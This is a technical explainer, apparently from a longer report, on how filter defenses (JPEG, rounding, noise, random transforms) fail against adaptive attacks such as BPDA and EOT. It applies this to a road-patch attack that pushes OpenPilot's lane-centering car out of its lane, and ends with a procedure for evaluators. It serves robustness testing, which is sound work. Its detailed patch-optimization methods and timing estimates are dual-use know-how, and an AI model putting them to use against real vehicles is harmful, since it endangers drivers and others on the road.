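In JPEG compression, the color conversion and the cosine transform pass gradients normally, and only the rounding of the coefficients blocks them. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which presents a method for altering personal photos to hinder deepfakes, measured the gradients through JPEG at qualities 50, 75 and 90. They were exactly zero at every pixel with standard JPEG, but non-zero at every pixel when the backward pass treated rounding as the identity.

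A zero gradient means only that tiny changes to the pixel leave the filter's output unchanged. Raising the pixel from 100 to 111 raises the output by 17 levels, which is more than the 11 levels the attacker added.

A zero gradient can badly mislead a tester. An optimizer that starts from an existing patch and receives a zero gradient returns the patch unchanged, so a supposedly adaptive test only tests a fixed attack. The objective that Sato and colleagues used also penalizes visible stains, and this penalty keeps its gradient because it does not pass through the filter. The optimizer could therefore fade the stains until none were left, and the filter would seem to have stopped the attack completely.

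Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where a defense's design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Rounding, random transformations and very long chains of computation can all cause this. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

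### BPDA step by step

BPDA needs a smooth function h that behaves roughly like the filter g. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Run the real filter on the frame to get z = g(x).
2. Run the detector on z and compute ∇_z J(f(z)), the direction in which the filtered frame should change.
3. Carry that direction back to the unfiltered frame through h, which gives h′(x)ᵀ ∇_z J(f(z)).
4. Move x a small step in the resulting direction and start again.

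The simplest choice is the identity, h(x) = x. Its slope is one, so step 3 copies the gradient unchanged. This choice is reasonable because a filter should return a frame that looks much like the original.

Suppose the detector's gradient keeps calling for a brighter pixel, and the attacker moves in steps of 4 levels through the 4-bit filter:

| Step | Input level | Filter output | True gradient |
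|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 102 | 0 |
| 1 | 104 | 102 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 102 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 119 | 0 |

The first two steps don't visibly change the output, and the third moves it by 17 levels. An attack that used the true gradient would still be at 100.

The identity is wrong for each pixel but about right for the average over a group. If the pixels in a stain are spread evenly over a 17-level step, raising all of them by 4 levels moves about 4 in 17 across a jump in the filter's output. The output for each of those pixels rises by 17, so the average output rises by about 4, as it would under the identity. A stain near the car covers hundreds of pixels, and the detector combines many of them.

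The errors slow the attack down. A step may change a pixel too much, and then the gradient reverses and a later step changes it back. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack because its steps are inexact.

Rounding can also actually block some faint changes. If an attacker may change each pixel by only 8 levels, a pixel at 100 can't reach the point just above 110 where its rounded value jumps up. But the default dirty road patch changes some pixels by up to 51 levels, which is three steps of a 4-bit filter.

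The real filter should stay in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective, or failed completely, on some of the defenses they studied. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), however, uses smooth rounding in both passes for JPEG and reduced color precision. That can work if the smooth version is accurate, but the tester still has to score the finished patch with the real filter.

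### Which filters need a stand-in

| Filter | What happens to the gradient | Stand-in needed? |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Rounding makes it zero almost everywhere | Yes |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounding makes it zero almost everywhere | Yes |
| Gaussian blur | The backward pass blurs it with the same weights | No |
| Median blur | It goes to the pixel whose value the filter selected | No |
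| Gaussian noise | It passes unchanged, but varies with the random draw | No |
| Autoencoder | It passes through the network's layers | No |

Gaussian blur is linear, so its gradient is the same for every frame. A median filter with a 5×5 window outputs the median of the 25 pixel values in it. A small change to the median pixel changes the output by the same amount, while a small change to any of the other 24 has no effect, so the gradient is sparse but correct.

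*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al.) attacked median blur this way and found that it gave little protection. On MNIST, the attack fooled a classifier behind a 3-by-3 median filter on every image, with an average L2 change of 1.29, compared with 1.38 for the unfiltered classifier. A 5-by-5 filter made the attack easier, lowering the average change to 0.61, probably because it damages digits whose strokes are only a few pixels wide.

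Even a blur can block gradients because of how it is implemented. Ordinary image libraries often round their results to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and machine-learning software usually can't trace a gradient through a call to an outside library. The tester then has to rewrite the blur in the machine-learning software or use BPDA.

### When the identity is a poor stand-in

The identity becomes less accurate as the filter changes the frame more. At JPEG quality 1, the detector's gradient may point toward narrow stripes that the encoder will erase unless they rise and fall by at least 22.5 levels. The identity passes this gradient back unchanged, so the optimizer spends steps on detail that never reaches the detector.

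Differentiable JPEG is a closer stand-in. It carries out the steps of JPEG that affect the image and replaces only the rounding with a curve. In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, proposed

r(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³

where u is a coefficient divided by its entry in the quantization table. The curve never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(u − round(u))², which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients that are close to a jump, where a small push changes the output.

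Shin and Song tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 7/255 and had to make the classifier output one specific wrong label out of 1,000. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Attack optimized for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
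| All four cases together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Testing with only the fixed attack would have made quality 25 appear to stop nearly every attack. The middle row shows that an attack prepared for one quality setting often fails at another, so a tester has to optimize for the exact setting in the car to avoid overestimating the defense. Hiding that setting would not help much, because an attacker can optimize for several settings at once.

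Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found in *Differentiable JPEG* that earlier differentiable versions of JPEG become inaccurate under strong compression because they omit details of the real encoder, such as the cap of 255 on quantization table entries. Shin and Song's formula leaves out this cap. At quality 1, a tester who relied on their formula alone could therefore conclude that the filter erases a strong stain, when an encoder with the cap makes the stain stand out more.

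The 2024 version also models the cap, the rounding of the table entries and the limits on pixel values. It matched real JPEG more closely than the best earlier version by 3.47 decibels on average, which roughly halves the squared error. Under strong compression the gain reached 9.51 decibels, which cuts the squared error to about a ninth.

An attacker can also keep exact JPEG in the forward pass and choose only the slope of the rounding step. For a gray stain, a constant slope of one gives the same result as using the identity for the whole filter, because the cosine transform and its inverse cancel. Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, compared the constant slope with the slope of the cubic curve. An attack lowered a classifier's accuracy, averaged over all quality settings, to 25.3% with the constant slope and to 7.2% with the curve. The thesis is inconsistent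 about how large the attack's changes to the images were. If the constant slope was tested with the smaller changes, the matching figure for the curve is 15.0%, which still favors the curve.

The identity function cannot stand in for every defense. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds, so the output has a different format from the input. To compute gradients, Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a ramp. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, BPDA reduced accuracy to zero, whereas the attack in the original thermometer encoding paper had left it at 50%.

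An attacker can also train a network to imitate the filter and use that network in the backward pass. *Keep It Real* compared all these approaches on a JPEG filter in front of an ImageNet classifier, with ten optimization steps per attack.

| Attack | Accuracy, changes up to 4/255 | Accuracy, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Fixed attack | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| BPDA with the identity | 18.7% | 10.0% |
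| Differentiable JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| BPDA with a trained network | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The crudest stand-in for the filter exposes most of its weakness and takes one line of code. Much of the remaining difference may come from the small number of steps. In a separate run on 5,000 images, a 400-step attack using differentiable JPEG cut accuracy at 4/255 to 0.3%.

Compression is a problem for faint attacks. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos argue in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that JPEG severely limits where attacks can be used, because an attack that keeps an image looking unchanged is especially sensitive to later processing. A road patch doesn't need to be this faint, because its stains can be visible.

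### Five filters on ImageNet and their defeat

The best-known filter defense to fail in this way comes from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Guo and colleagues tested five filters on ImageNet with the classifier ResNet-50, including JPEG compression at quality 75, rounding to 3 bits, and averaging the predictions for 30 random crops of the image.

The other two were more elaborate. Total variation minimization drops about half the pixels at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that fits the remaining pixels. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a store of a million 5-by-5-pixel pieces of clean photographs.

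Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker had access to the classifier but did not know about the filter. Their black-box attacker prepared the images using an ordinary classifier, while the defender used one trained on filtered images. Both are fixed attacks, so neither percentage measures protection against an attacker who knows the filter. The stronger results also depended on retraining the classifier.

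The researchers did consider an informed attacker. They expected median filters to be weak because gradients pass through them, and argued that a strong filter should be random and have no usable gradient. JPEG and bit-depth reduction performed poorly even in their gray-box test with retrained classifiers.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked each filter on its own, using 1,000 random ImageNet images and a different classifier, InceptionV3. Each attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label.

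| Filter | Method |
|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | EOT, which averages over random draws |
| Bit-depth reduction | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimization | EOT and BPDA together |
| Image quilting | EOT and BPDA together |

Against the strongest defense, the attack produced the chosen label every time and reduced accuracy to 0%. It used a normalized L2 change of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. The results table lists this as a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel, or about 1.3 gray levels. (The paper's text gives 0.05, but 0.005 fits the normalized figure.) The dirty road patch changes the road by about 17 levels on the same measure, thirteen times as much.

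The attack succeeded against fairly mild settings, where the identity approximates the filter well. This does not show that the identity would also be enough against JPEG at quality 1. Athalye and colleagues also note that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

### When a gradient exists but is useless

Checking for a zero gradient detects plain rounding, but a non-zero gradient can still be useless to an attack. *Keep It Real* found an example in Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images. With Hyperprior as the filter, a classifier was correct on 78.7% of unaltered images. An attack of 4/255 that used Hyperprior's own gradient left accuracy at 78.8%, so the attack appeared to have no effect.

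A fixed attack of the same size lowered accuracy to 48.8%, BPDA with the identity function to 10.9%, and BPDA with a trained network to 1.0%. When the researchers replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, the attack performed about the same as before. The filter had obscured the gradient that attacks rely on, but it was still vulnerable.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this problem, and Hyperprior shows two of them. The attack that ignored the filter worked better than the one that used its gradient, and allowing larger changes barely helped the attack, with accuracy still at 77.8% at 16/255 and 400 steps. The other signs are that a single large step works better than many small ones, random guessing succeeds where the gradient attack fails, and an attack with no limit on its changes still sometimes fails.

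### Combining weak filters

A defense might combine several filters in the hope that together they stop more attacks than one would. Xu and colleagues did this in their alarm, which goes off when predictions disagree. They intended rounding to remove small changes to many pixels and a median filter to remove large changes to a few.

He et al. attacked the combination of median filtering and rounding by following the gradients for the original and median-filtered images together. They left out the rounded image, which provides no gradient, but checked after each step whether the attack got past the full system, including rounding. The attack succeeded on every image they tried.

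| Defense | Average L2 change, MNIST | Average L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Both, with the alarm | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, the combination required changes 23% larger than rounding alone did. On CIFAR-10 it required smaller changes, even though an image that gets past the combined system should nearly always fool the rounded classifier too. The attack on rounding alone had probably not found the smallest change that would work; the size of a successful attack is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs.

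Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the same system on both image collections by strengthening existing attacks, and the altered images still looked almost unchanged.

He et al. also combined three attack detectors that others had designed separately. The change needed to fool the detectors on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. They suggest that combining helped so little because attacks transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one detector often fools another. Transfer rates ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the pair, so transfer is probably only part of the reason. The attacker can also optimize against all the detectors at once.

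SHIELD, a later defense, combined JPEG compression at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80 with a majority vote among several classifiers trained on compressed images. The vote blocks gradients, as rounding does. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes how to attack the whole system by using differentiable JPEG, averaging the classifiers' scores instead of counting votes, and averaging over the four qualities.

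### A newer case for compression

More recent compression defenses use neural networks instead of JPEG. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) proposed one such defense, learned compression. Some of the same researchers then attacked learned compression more thoroughly in *Keep It Real*. They concluded that repeated compression, which had looked promising, helped mostly by obscuring the gradient.

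They did find one kind of compression that held up better. Some networks replace lost detail with invented but realistic texture, such as leaves on a tree. With one of these, CRDR, a classifier was correct on 62.0% of unaltered images. An attack of 4/255 with 400 steps reduced this to 19.2%, compared with 7.7% when the researchers set the same network to produce less realistic images. They argue that poor gradients don't explain the advantage, because the more realistic setting did not make the attacker's objective any more irregular.

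However, the number of steps mattered greatly. After ten steps, accuracy at 4/255 was still 36.1%, almost twice the final figure. Accuracy hardly changed between 200 and 400 steps, which suggests that this attack had nearly reached its limit, though a different attack might lower accuracy further.

CRDR takes about 15 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card when processing 100 images, which is fast enough to consider for a car. But it protects less as the changes to the image get larger. After 400 attack steps, accuracy was 6.5% with changes of up to 8/255 and 1.3% with changes of up to 16/255. The dirty road patch makes even larger changes, up to 51/255.

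## Attacking through filters that use randomness

An attacker can compute gradients through added noise, but the noise changes with every frame, and so does the gradient. A change to the stains that misleads the detector under one noise pattern may do little under the next. Any filter with random settings causes the same problem, such as a JPEG filter that draws a new quality for each frame. An attacker can respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result over many random draws.

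### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Write g_θ for the filter with random values θ. A simple attack computes the gradient for one θ, which the car will almost certainly never draw again. EOT instead maximizes

E_θ[ J(f(g_θ(x))) ]

which is the attacker's objective averaged over everything the filter might draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

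∇ₓ E_θ[ J(f(g_θ(x))) ] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ J(f(g_θⱼ(x)))

The attacker takes new draws at every step. If the filter also rounds values, BPDA supplies each gradient.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.2 across draws and a standard deviation of 1. Brightening the pixel helps the attack on average, but the gradient from a single draw is often negative. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed, the average over k draws has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√k). The table assumes an optimization of 200 steps over 20 frames (one second of driving), with 10 milliseconds per gradient.

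| Draws per step (k) | Sign correct | Gradients to compute | Time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 4,000 | 40 seconds |
| 25 | 84% | 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 98% | 400,000 | 67 minutes |

With 100 draws, testing 80 scenarios would take 89 hours on one graphics chip. This slows the tester but does little to protect a car, because an attacker prepares the patch only once, in advance. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

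An attacker may not need 100 draws, because single draws add up over many steps. If the pixel moves by a fixed amount each time, and in the right direction 58% of the time, about 116 of 200 steps will be right and 84 wrong. The pixel then has about a 99% chance of ending up on the right side of its starting point. An attack with a road patch can also average over frames. Sato and colleagues combine the gradients from all frames before each update, so with fresh noise in every frame, one pass over 20 frames includes 20 draws.

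### The same method for two different problems

Studies of physical attacks often use EOT for its original purpose, making a pattern on an object work from many viewpoints. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method because ordinary adversarial images often stop working when the camera angle or the light changes. The researchers included random changes of distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise in the optimization, then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. A classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball made the same way was labeled an espresso in 59 of 100.

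In that case, the randomness comes from the environment, so the attacker has to guess its distribution. A wider range of conditions generally requires larger changes to the pattern. When the randomness comes from a filter in the defense, an attacker who has the filter's code knows the distribution exactly.

A patch optimized over a thousand viewpoints without the filter is still a fixed attack. Readers therefore have to check what a study averaged over when it reports using EOT. A test of a noise filter on a moving car must account for both the noise and the changing view.

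### Why averaging over viewpoints did poorly on the road

Sato and colleagues compared their own attack with a baseline that used EOT over viewpoints, with no filter. The baseline optimized the patch in a single camera frame, randomly shifting the view by up to 0.735 m on highways or 0.285 m on local roads and changing the viewing angle by up to 5.8°. They repeated this for each frame that showed the whole patch, usually the first four, and kept the best result. A second baseline drew straight white lines on the road and tried every position.

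| Length of patch area | Motion-based attack | Single-frame EOT | Drawn lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The motion-based attack beat single-frame EOT by exactly 50 percentage points at 36 m and by 66 to 74 points at the shorter lengths. (The figure of 90.75% must contain a small error, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of 80 scenarios.)

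The baseline probably failed because it averaged over the wrong views. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car moves about 1 m between frames, so if the same limits applied to forward shifts, the shifts were too short to reach the next frame. The random views were also independent of the attack, so in an attack to the left, half of them were from the right of the starting position, where a successful attack would not take the car. The motion-based method calculates how the car responds to each frame and optimizes the patch for the views that result.

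How well EOT works therefore depends on how closely the distribution it uses matches the real one. EOT could still work well against a noise filter, despite the poor result for viewpoints, because the attacker knows the filter's distribution.

### Random resizing and a barrage of transformations

An early random defense for image classifiers resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it at random to 331. The strongest attack its inventors tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they called averaging over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, with changes of at most 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten random draws.

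Semantic segmentation is closer to lane detection, since the network labels every pixel. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested several random filters that had seemed effective. Against attacks using EOT over 10 draws, random JPEG compression and random blur gave only marginal protection, and random color changes gave none.

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019), Raff, Sylvester and colleagues tried to resist such attacks with far more randomness. Their defense, BaRT, draws from 25 kinds of transformation, including noise and reduced color precision, and applies up to ten in random order. The team could always defeat any single transformation used alone. For ten combined, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports ImageNet accuracy of 65% on clean images and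 36% under attack, compared with 76% and 0% for an undefended network of the same type. An adversarially trained network scored 1.5% under attack, which is the source of the claim that BaRT was 24 times better.

The attack on BaRT used both EOT and BPDA, with small trained networks as stand-ins for the transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found that these stand-ins were the attack's weak point. The Berkeley researchers rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and attacked it with changes of up to 16/255. All the attacks in this table used EOT and differed only in how they carried gradients back through the transformations.

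| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Trained stand-ins for most of them, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| Identity for all of them | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% |

A trained stand-in worked better than the identity for JPEG compression alone, but worse for BaRT. Each output pixel of the stand-in depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it could not imitate a random crop, which moves pixels much farther. BaRT also applies its transformations in sequence, so one bad stand-in can spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

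The Berkeley researchers then built the strongest random defense they could. They used only transformations with usable gradients and tuned the transformations' settings by automated search. The next table compares attacks on this defense, including AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy, Imagenette | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
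| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| The researchers' improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Testing only with ordinary EOT would have overestimated the defense elevenfold on Imagenette. The improved attack averages the network's raw outputs over the draws before computing the objective, and it favors gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Its optimizer also combines several running averages of past gradients. The optimizer alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other changes, without any running average, lowered it to 51%. The gradients of the strongest attacks varied least between draws.

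AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops once it has fooled the classifier, and against a randomized defense a single success may be luck.

The defense did keep 29.9% on CIFAR-10, but two forms of adversarial training without random transformations kept 45% to 47%.

### When single draws are enough

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues questioned whether attackers need EOT in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They repeated published attacks on five random defenses with one random draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. The attack on random resizing and padding succeeded every time after 200 gradient computations, while the earlier EOT attack had used 30,000. As in the pixel example, the many steps of an ordinary attack already average over the randomness.

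EOT did help against strong noise. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded in 40.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw, though both attacks computed the same number of gradients. That noise is ten times as strong as the strongest setting in the OpenPilot test, so a patch attack on OpenPilot's noise filter might gain little from extra draws. The Berkeley results are a reason to try both one draw and several draws per step before relying on this, since the choice of optimizer and objective can matter more than the number of draws.

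### Why training for the noise removes the protection

A random filter disrupts the network's predictions as well as the attack, so designers often retrain the network on filtered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defense. If the network gives the same answer for every random draw of the filter as it gives without the filter, an attack on the unfiltered network works just as well on the filtered one.

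They prove a version of this for a very simple classifier. The inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks at the sign. The filter adds noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker can shift the input by up to ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

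| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Filter, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Filter, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The filter never raises the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack (last column). Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the filter appears to help only because that column leaves out inputs the classifier already gets wrong without an attack. The adjustment then removes part of this apparent gain, and the vote removes the rest.

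The experiments on real images followed the same pattern. After the model was retrained on images processed by a smaller version of BaRT, its accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and attacks succeeded almost every time. With strong added noise, attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label almost always failed before retraining and succeeded far more often afterwards.

The OpenPilot test fits this argument, because the noise settings that stopped some attacks also made normal driving worse. Retraining the lane detector on noisy frames might fix the driving, but it would probably also remove much of the apparent protection. Separately, training on noise can make the network itself more robust, and Gao and colleagues do not dispute the guarantees of randomized smoothing.

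### Random defenses since 2025

Researchers still propose random defenses, and some justify them by how much computing an attack takes. *MOAT* (2026), which protects image networks against attacks designed to slow them down, resizes each image at random so that an attacker needs EOT. It keeps the randomness moderate because too much would hurt accuracy on normal images. NVIDIA also cited the computing needed to attack BaRT, whose tests took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a multi-processor machine for AI work. Three years later, the Berkeley team had a much stronger attack on BaRT. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from a series of attacks that randomness rarely helps unless a defense has a principled reason for using it.

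The number of draws can still change a result considerably. In tests of *DRIFT*, raising it from 5 to 20 lowered the measured accuracy by about 6 points for changes of 1/255 and by about 19 points for changes of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, so even 20 may have been too few.

Averaging also works for attackers who can't compute gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attack that only queries a classifier and averages its outputs over repeated queries. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defense and about 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defense, which scales the classifier's output scores at random.

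The most favorable recent result comes from the tests on web-shopping agents in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. The attacker could make visible changes of up to 64/255, slightly more than the dirty road patch's 51/255, and averaged over only two noise draws per step. This attack removed most of the protection from plain added noise. A diffusion-based purifier lost less, falling from 87.5% to 57.5%, and a version with more noise fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. A better attack could lower these figures. The version with less noise also combined four draws for each page, at about a second per draw on an Nvidia H100, which is far too slow for a car. Still, the results suggest that randomness combined with a strong denoiser can do better than noise alone.

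### Fresh noise in every frame

A classifier makes one random draw for a photograph, and the attacker has to beat that draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how much this weakens EOT against diffusion purifiers, and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the EOT gradient and the gradient for the draw the defense actually used. A car, by contrast, draws new noise twenty times a second, so a road patch only needs to push the steering in the attacker's intended direction on average.

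A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the patch works in a share p of the frames. Each of these turns the steering by the maximum of 1.25°, and every other frame turns it back by the same amount. Using Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3 mm for a single frame at 45 mph, the average deviation after n frames is

(2p − 1) × 0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

| Share of frames in which the patch works | Time to leave the lane on a local road |
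|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 s |
| 90% | 0.75 s |
| 80% | 0.85 s |
| 70% | 0.95 s |
| 60% | 1.20 s |

Noise that defeats the pattern in 30% of draws would count as 30% protection in a test on single photographs, but by this estimate it delays the lane departure by a quarter of a second on the road. Results would vary between drives, so the noise would keep some cars in the lane, while others would leave it sooner than average.

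If the patch works in fewer than half the frames, the steering returns to the lane on average, which favors the defense. EOT maximizes the attacker's average objective, so it helps the patch work in more than half. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge a random defense by its average prediction over enough draws, and says researchers typically use 10 to 30. A car's steering averages over frames in a similar way.

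This resembles the vote in Gao and colleagues' example, which made the classifier as accurate and as vulnerable as it was without the filter. If the noise is mild enough for the car to drive normally, the errors it adds mostly cancel out, and the bend caused by the patch remains.

A designer could prevent this averaging by keeping one random setting, such as a blur width or a JPEG quality, for a whole drive. But a setting that impairs steering would then do so for the whole drive. The patch also stays on the road as other cars pass, so if it works against only 20% of the settings, about one car in five will still leave its lane.

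## Running and judging an adaptive test on a lane-centering system

An adaptive test for lane centering puts the filter, the lane detector and a simulated car in one loop and optimizes each road patch against the whole loop. An evaluator can run it on recorded frames or in a driving simulator, without a real car or a printed patch.

### Fixing the filter and describing the attacker

The evaluator first freezes the filter's code, settings, library version and place in the software, because two JPEG encoders can treat the same stain very differently even when both are set to quality 1. If an engineer later changes a setting, the existing patches become a fixed attack and the evaluator has to optimize new ones.

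The evaluator then writes down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model. Without one, a defender can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim. For a dirty road patch, it could read:

- **Goal:** make the car leave its lane in less than 2.5 seconds.
- **Knowledge:** the detector, the controller, the car's dimensions, and the filter's code and settings, including the distribution of any random draws.
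- **Capabilities:** gray stains, darker than lane paint, within a patch of a stated size that leaves the real lane lines visible.

A defender may want to keep part of the filter secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it. Fresh noise in every frame meets both conditions, but a JPEG quality setting or autoencoder weights stored in every car do not.

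### Putting the filter inside the simulated drive

Sato and colleagues convert each recorded frame to a view from above, where it is easy to insert the patch and to shift the scene when the car leaves its recorded path. With a filter g added, each frame takes three steps:

1. xₜ = crop(camera(shift(Vₜ with P, Δₜ)))
2. (yₜ, mₜ) = f(g(xₜ), mₜ₋₁)
3. Sₜ₊₁ = move(Sₜ, steer(yₜ, Sₜ))

Vₜ is the bird's-eye view of the recorded frame, P is the patch, and Δₜ is the difference in position and heading between the simulated car and the recorded one. The camera function converts back to the driver's view, producing the synthesized frame xₜ, and g(xₜ) is the detector's input. The detector f returns its output yₜ and memory mₜ. Sₜ holds the car's position, heading and speed, and a simple model of vehicle motion updates it.

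The evaluator has to apply the filter after the patch, the shift and the crop. If the evaluator filters the recorded frames before inserting the patch, the patch's stains never pass through the filter. Filtering before the shift is also wrong, because the shift would smear the JPEG blocks in a way that no car's camera produces.

The memory makes the result depend on the order of the frames. The memory must be built from filtered frames, starting a few frames before the patch has any effect. Otherwise, the first part of the drive will combine filtered images with a memory of unfiltered ones. The gradient should also pass back through the memory, since a stain seen in one frame can influence the lane detected in the next. An attack that treats the memory as a constant leaves out this influence and may be too weak.

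The filter can change the car's path, so the evaluator has to rerun the driving simulation with the real filter on as the patch changes. Reusing frames from an attack on the unfiltered system would optimize the patch for views that the car's camera may never have when the filter is on.

Recorded frames can support this only near the original path. In an example from Sato and colleagues, the part of the image the detector uses is still complete after a shift of 1 m and a turn of 10°. That covers the distances needed to leave the lane, but a simulator is better for testing whether the car then recovers or hits something.

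### Choosing gradients and optimizing each scenario

The filter determines the kind of gradient: exact for blurring and autoencoders, BPDA for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and EOT for random filters.

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack on the complete defense and adding complexity only when that attack fails. They found that many published tests used an objective that was poorly matched to a successful attack, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed.

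In lane centering, the attack's objective could easily improve steadily while the car drives straight on. To compute gradients, Sato and colleagues take the desired path as the midline between the two detected lane lines, which leaves out the predicted path that OpenPilot blends in. If a strong filter lowers the detector's confidence in the lane lines, the car may mostly follow the predicted path, which the attack was not optimized to change. The evaluator can check for this problem by plotting the objective against the car's deviation for many patches. If they don't rise together, the objective should use OpenPilot's blend.

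The gradient also needs checking because it is approximate. Sato and colleagues project the gradients from all frames into the bird's-eye view and average them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch covers more pixels. They describe this as an approximation, and BPDA adds another. A simple check is to brighten a group of stain pixels, run the real filter and detector, and compare the change in the objective with the change predicted from the gradient. For a rounding filter, the group should contain many different brightness levels, or the result may show only whether one level happened to cross a rounding threshold.

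Each scenario needs its own optimization, because a patch made for one road and direction is a poor guide to the worst patch for another. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several random starting points and cite work in which using at least ten was effective. The patch from the unfiltered attack is another good starting point, since it already works on the detector.

If each gradient takes 10 milliseconds, running 1,000 steps over 50 frames (2.5 seconds) takes about 8 minutes. Running all 80 scenarios from the dirty road patch study would take 11 hours on one GPU, and using ten starting points would raise that to nearly five days. The scenarios are independent, so they can run in parallel on several GPUs.

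### Scoring the whole drive

The evaluator tests every finished patch with the real filter rather than a stand-in, and with new random draws if the filter is random. The tests should also include starting positions that the optimizer did not use. In their simulator tests of the undefended system, Sato and colleagues used 18 starting positions and repeated each run ten times.

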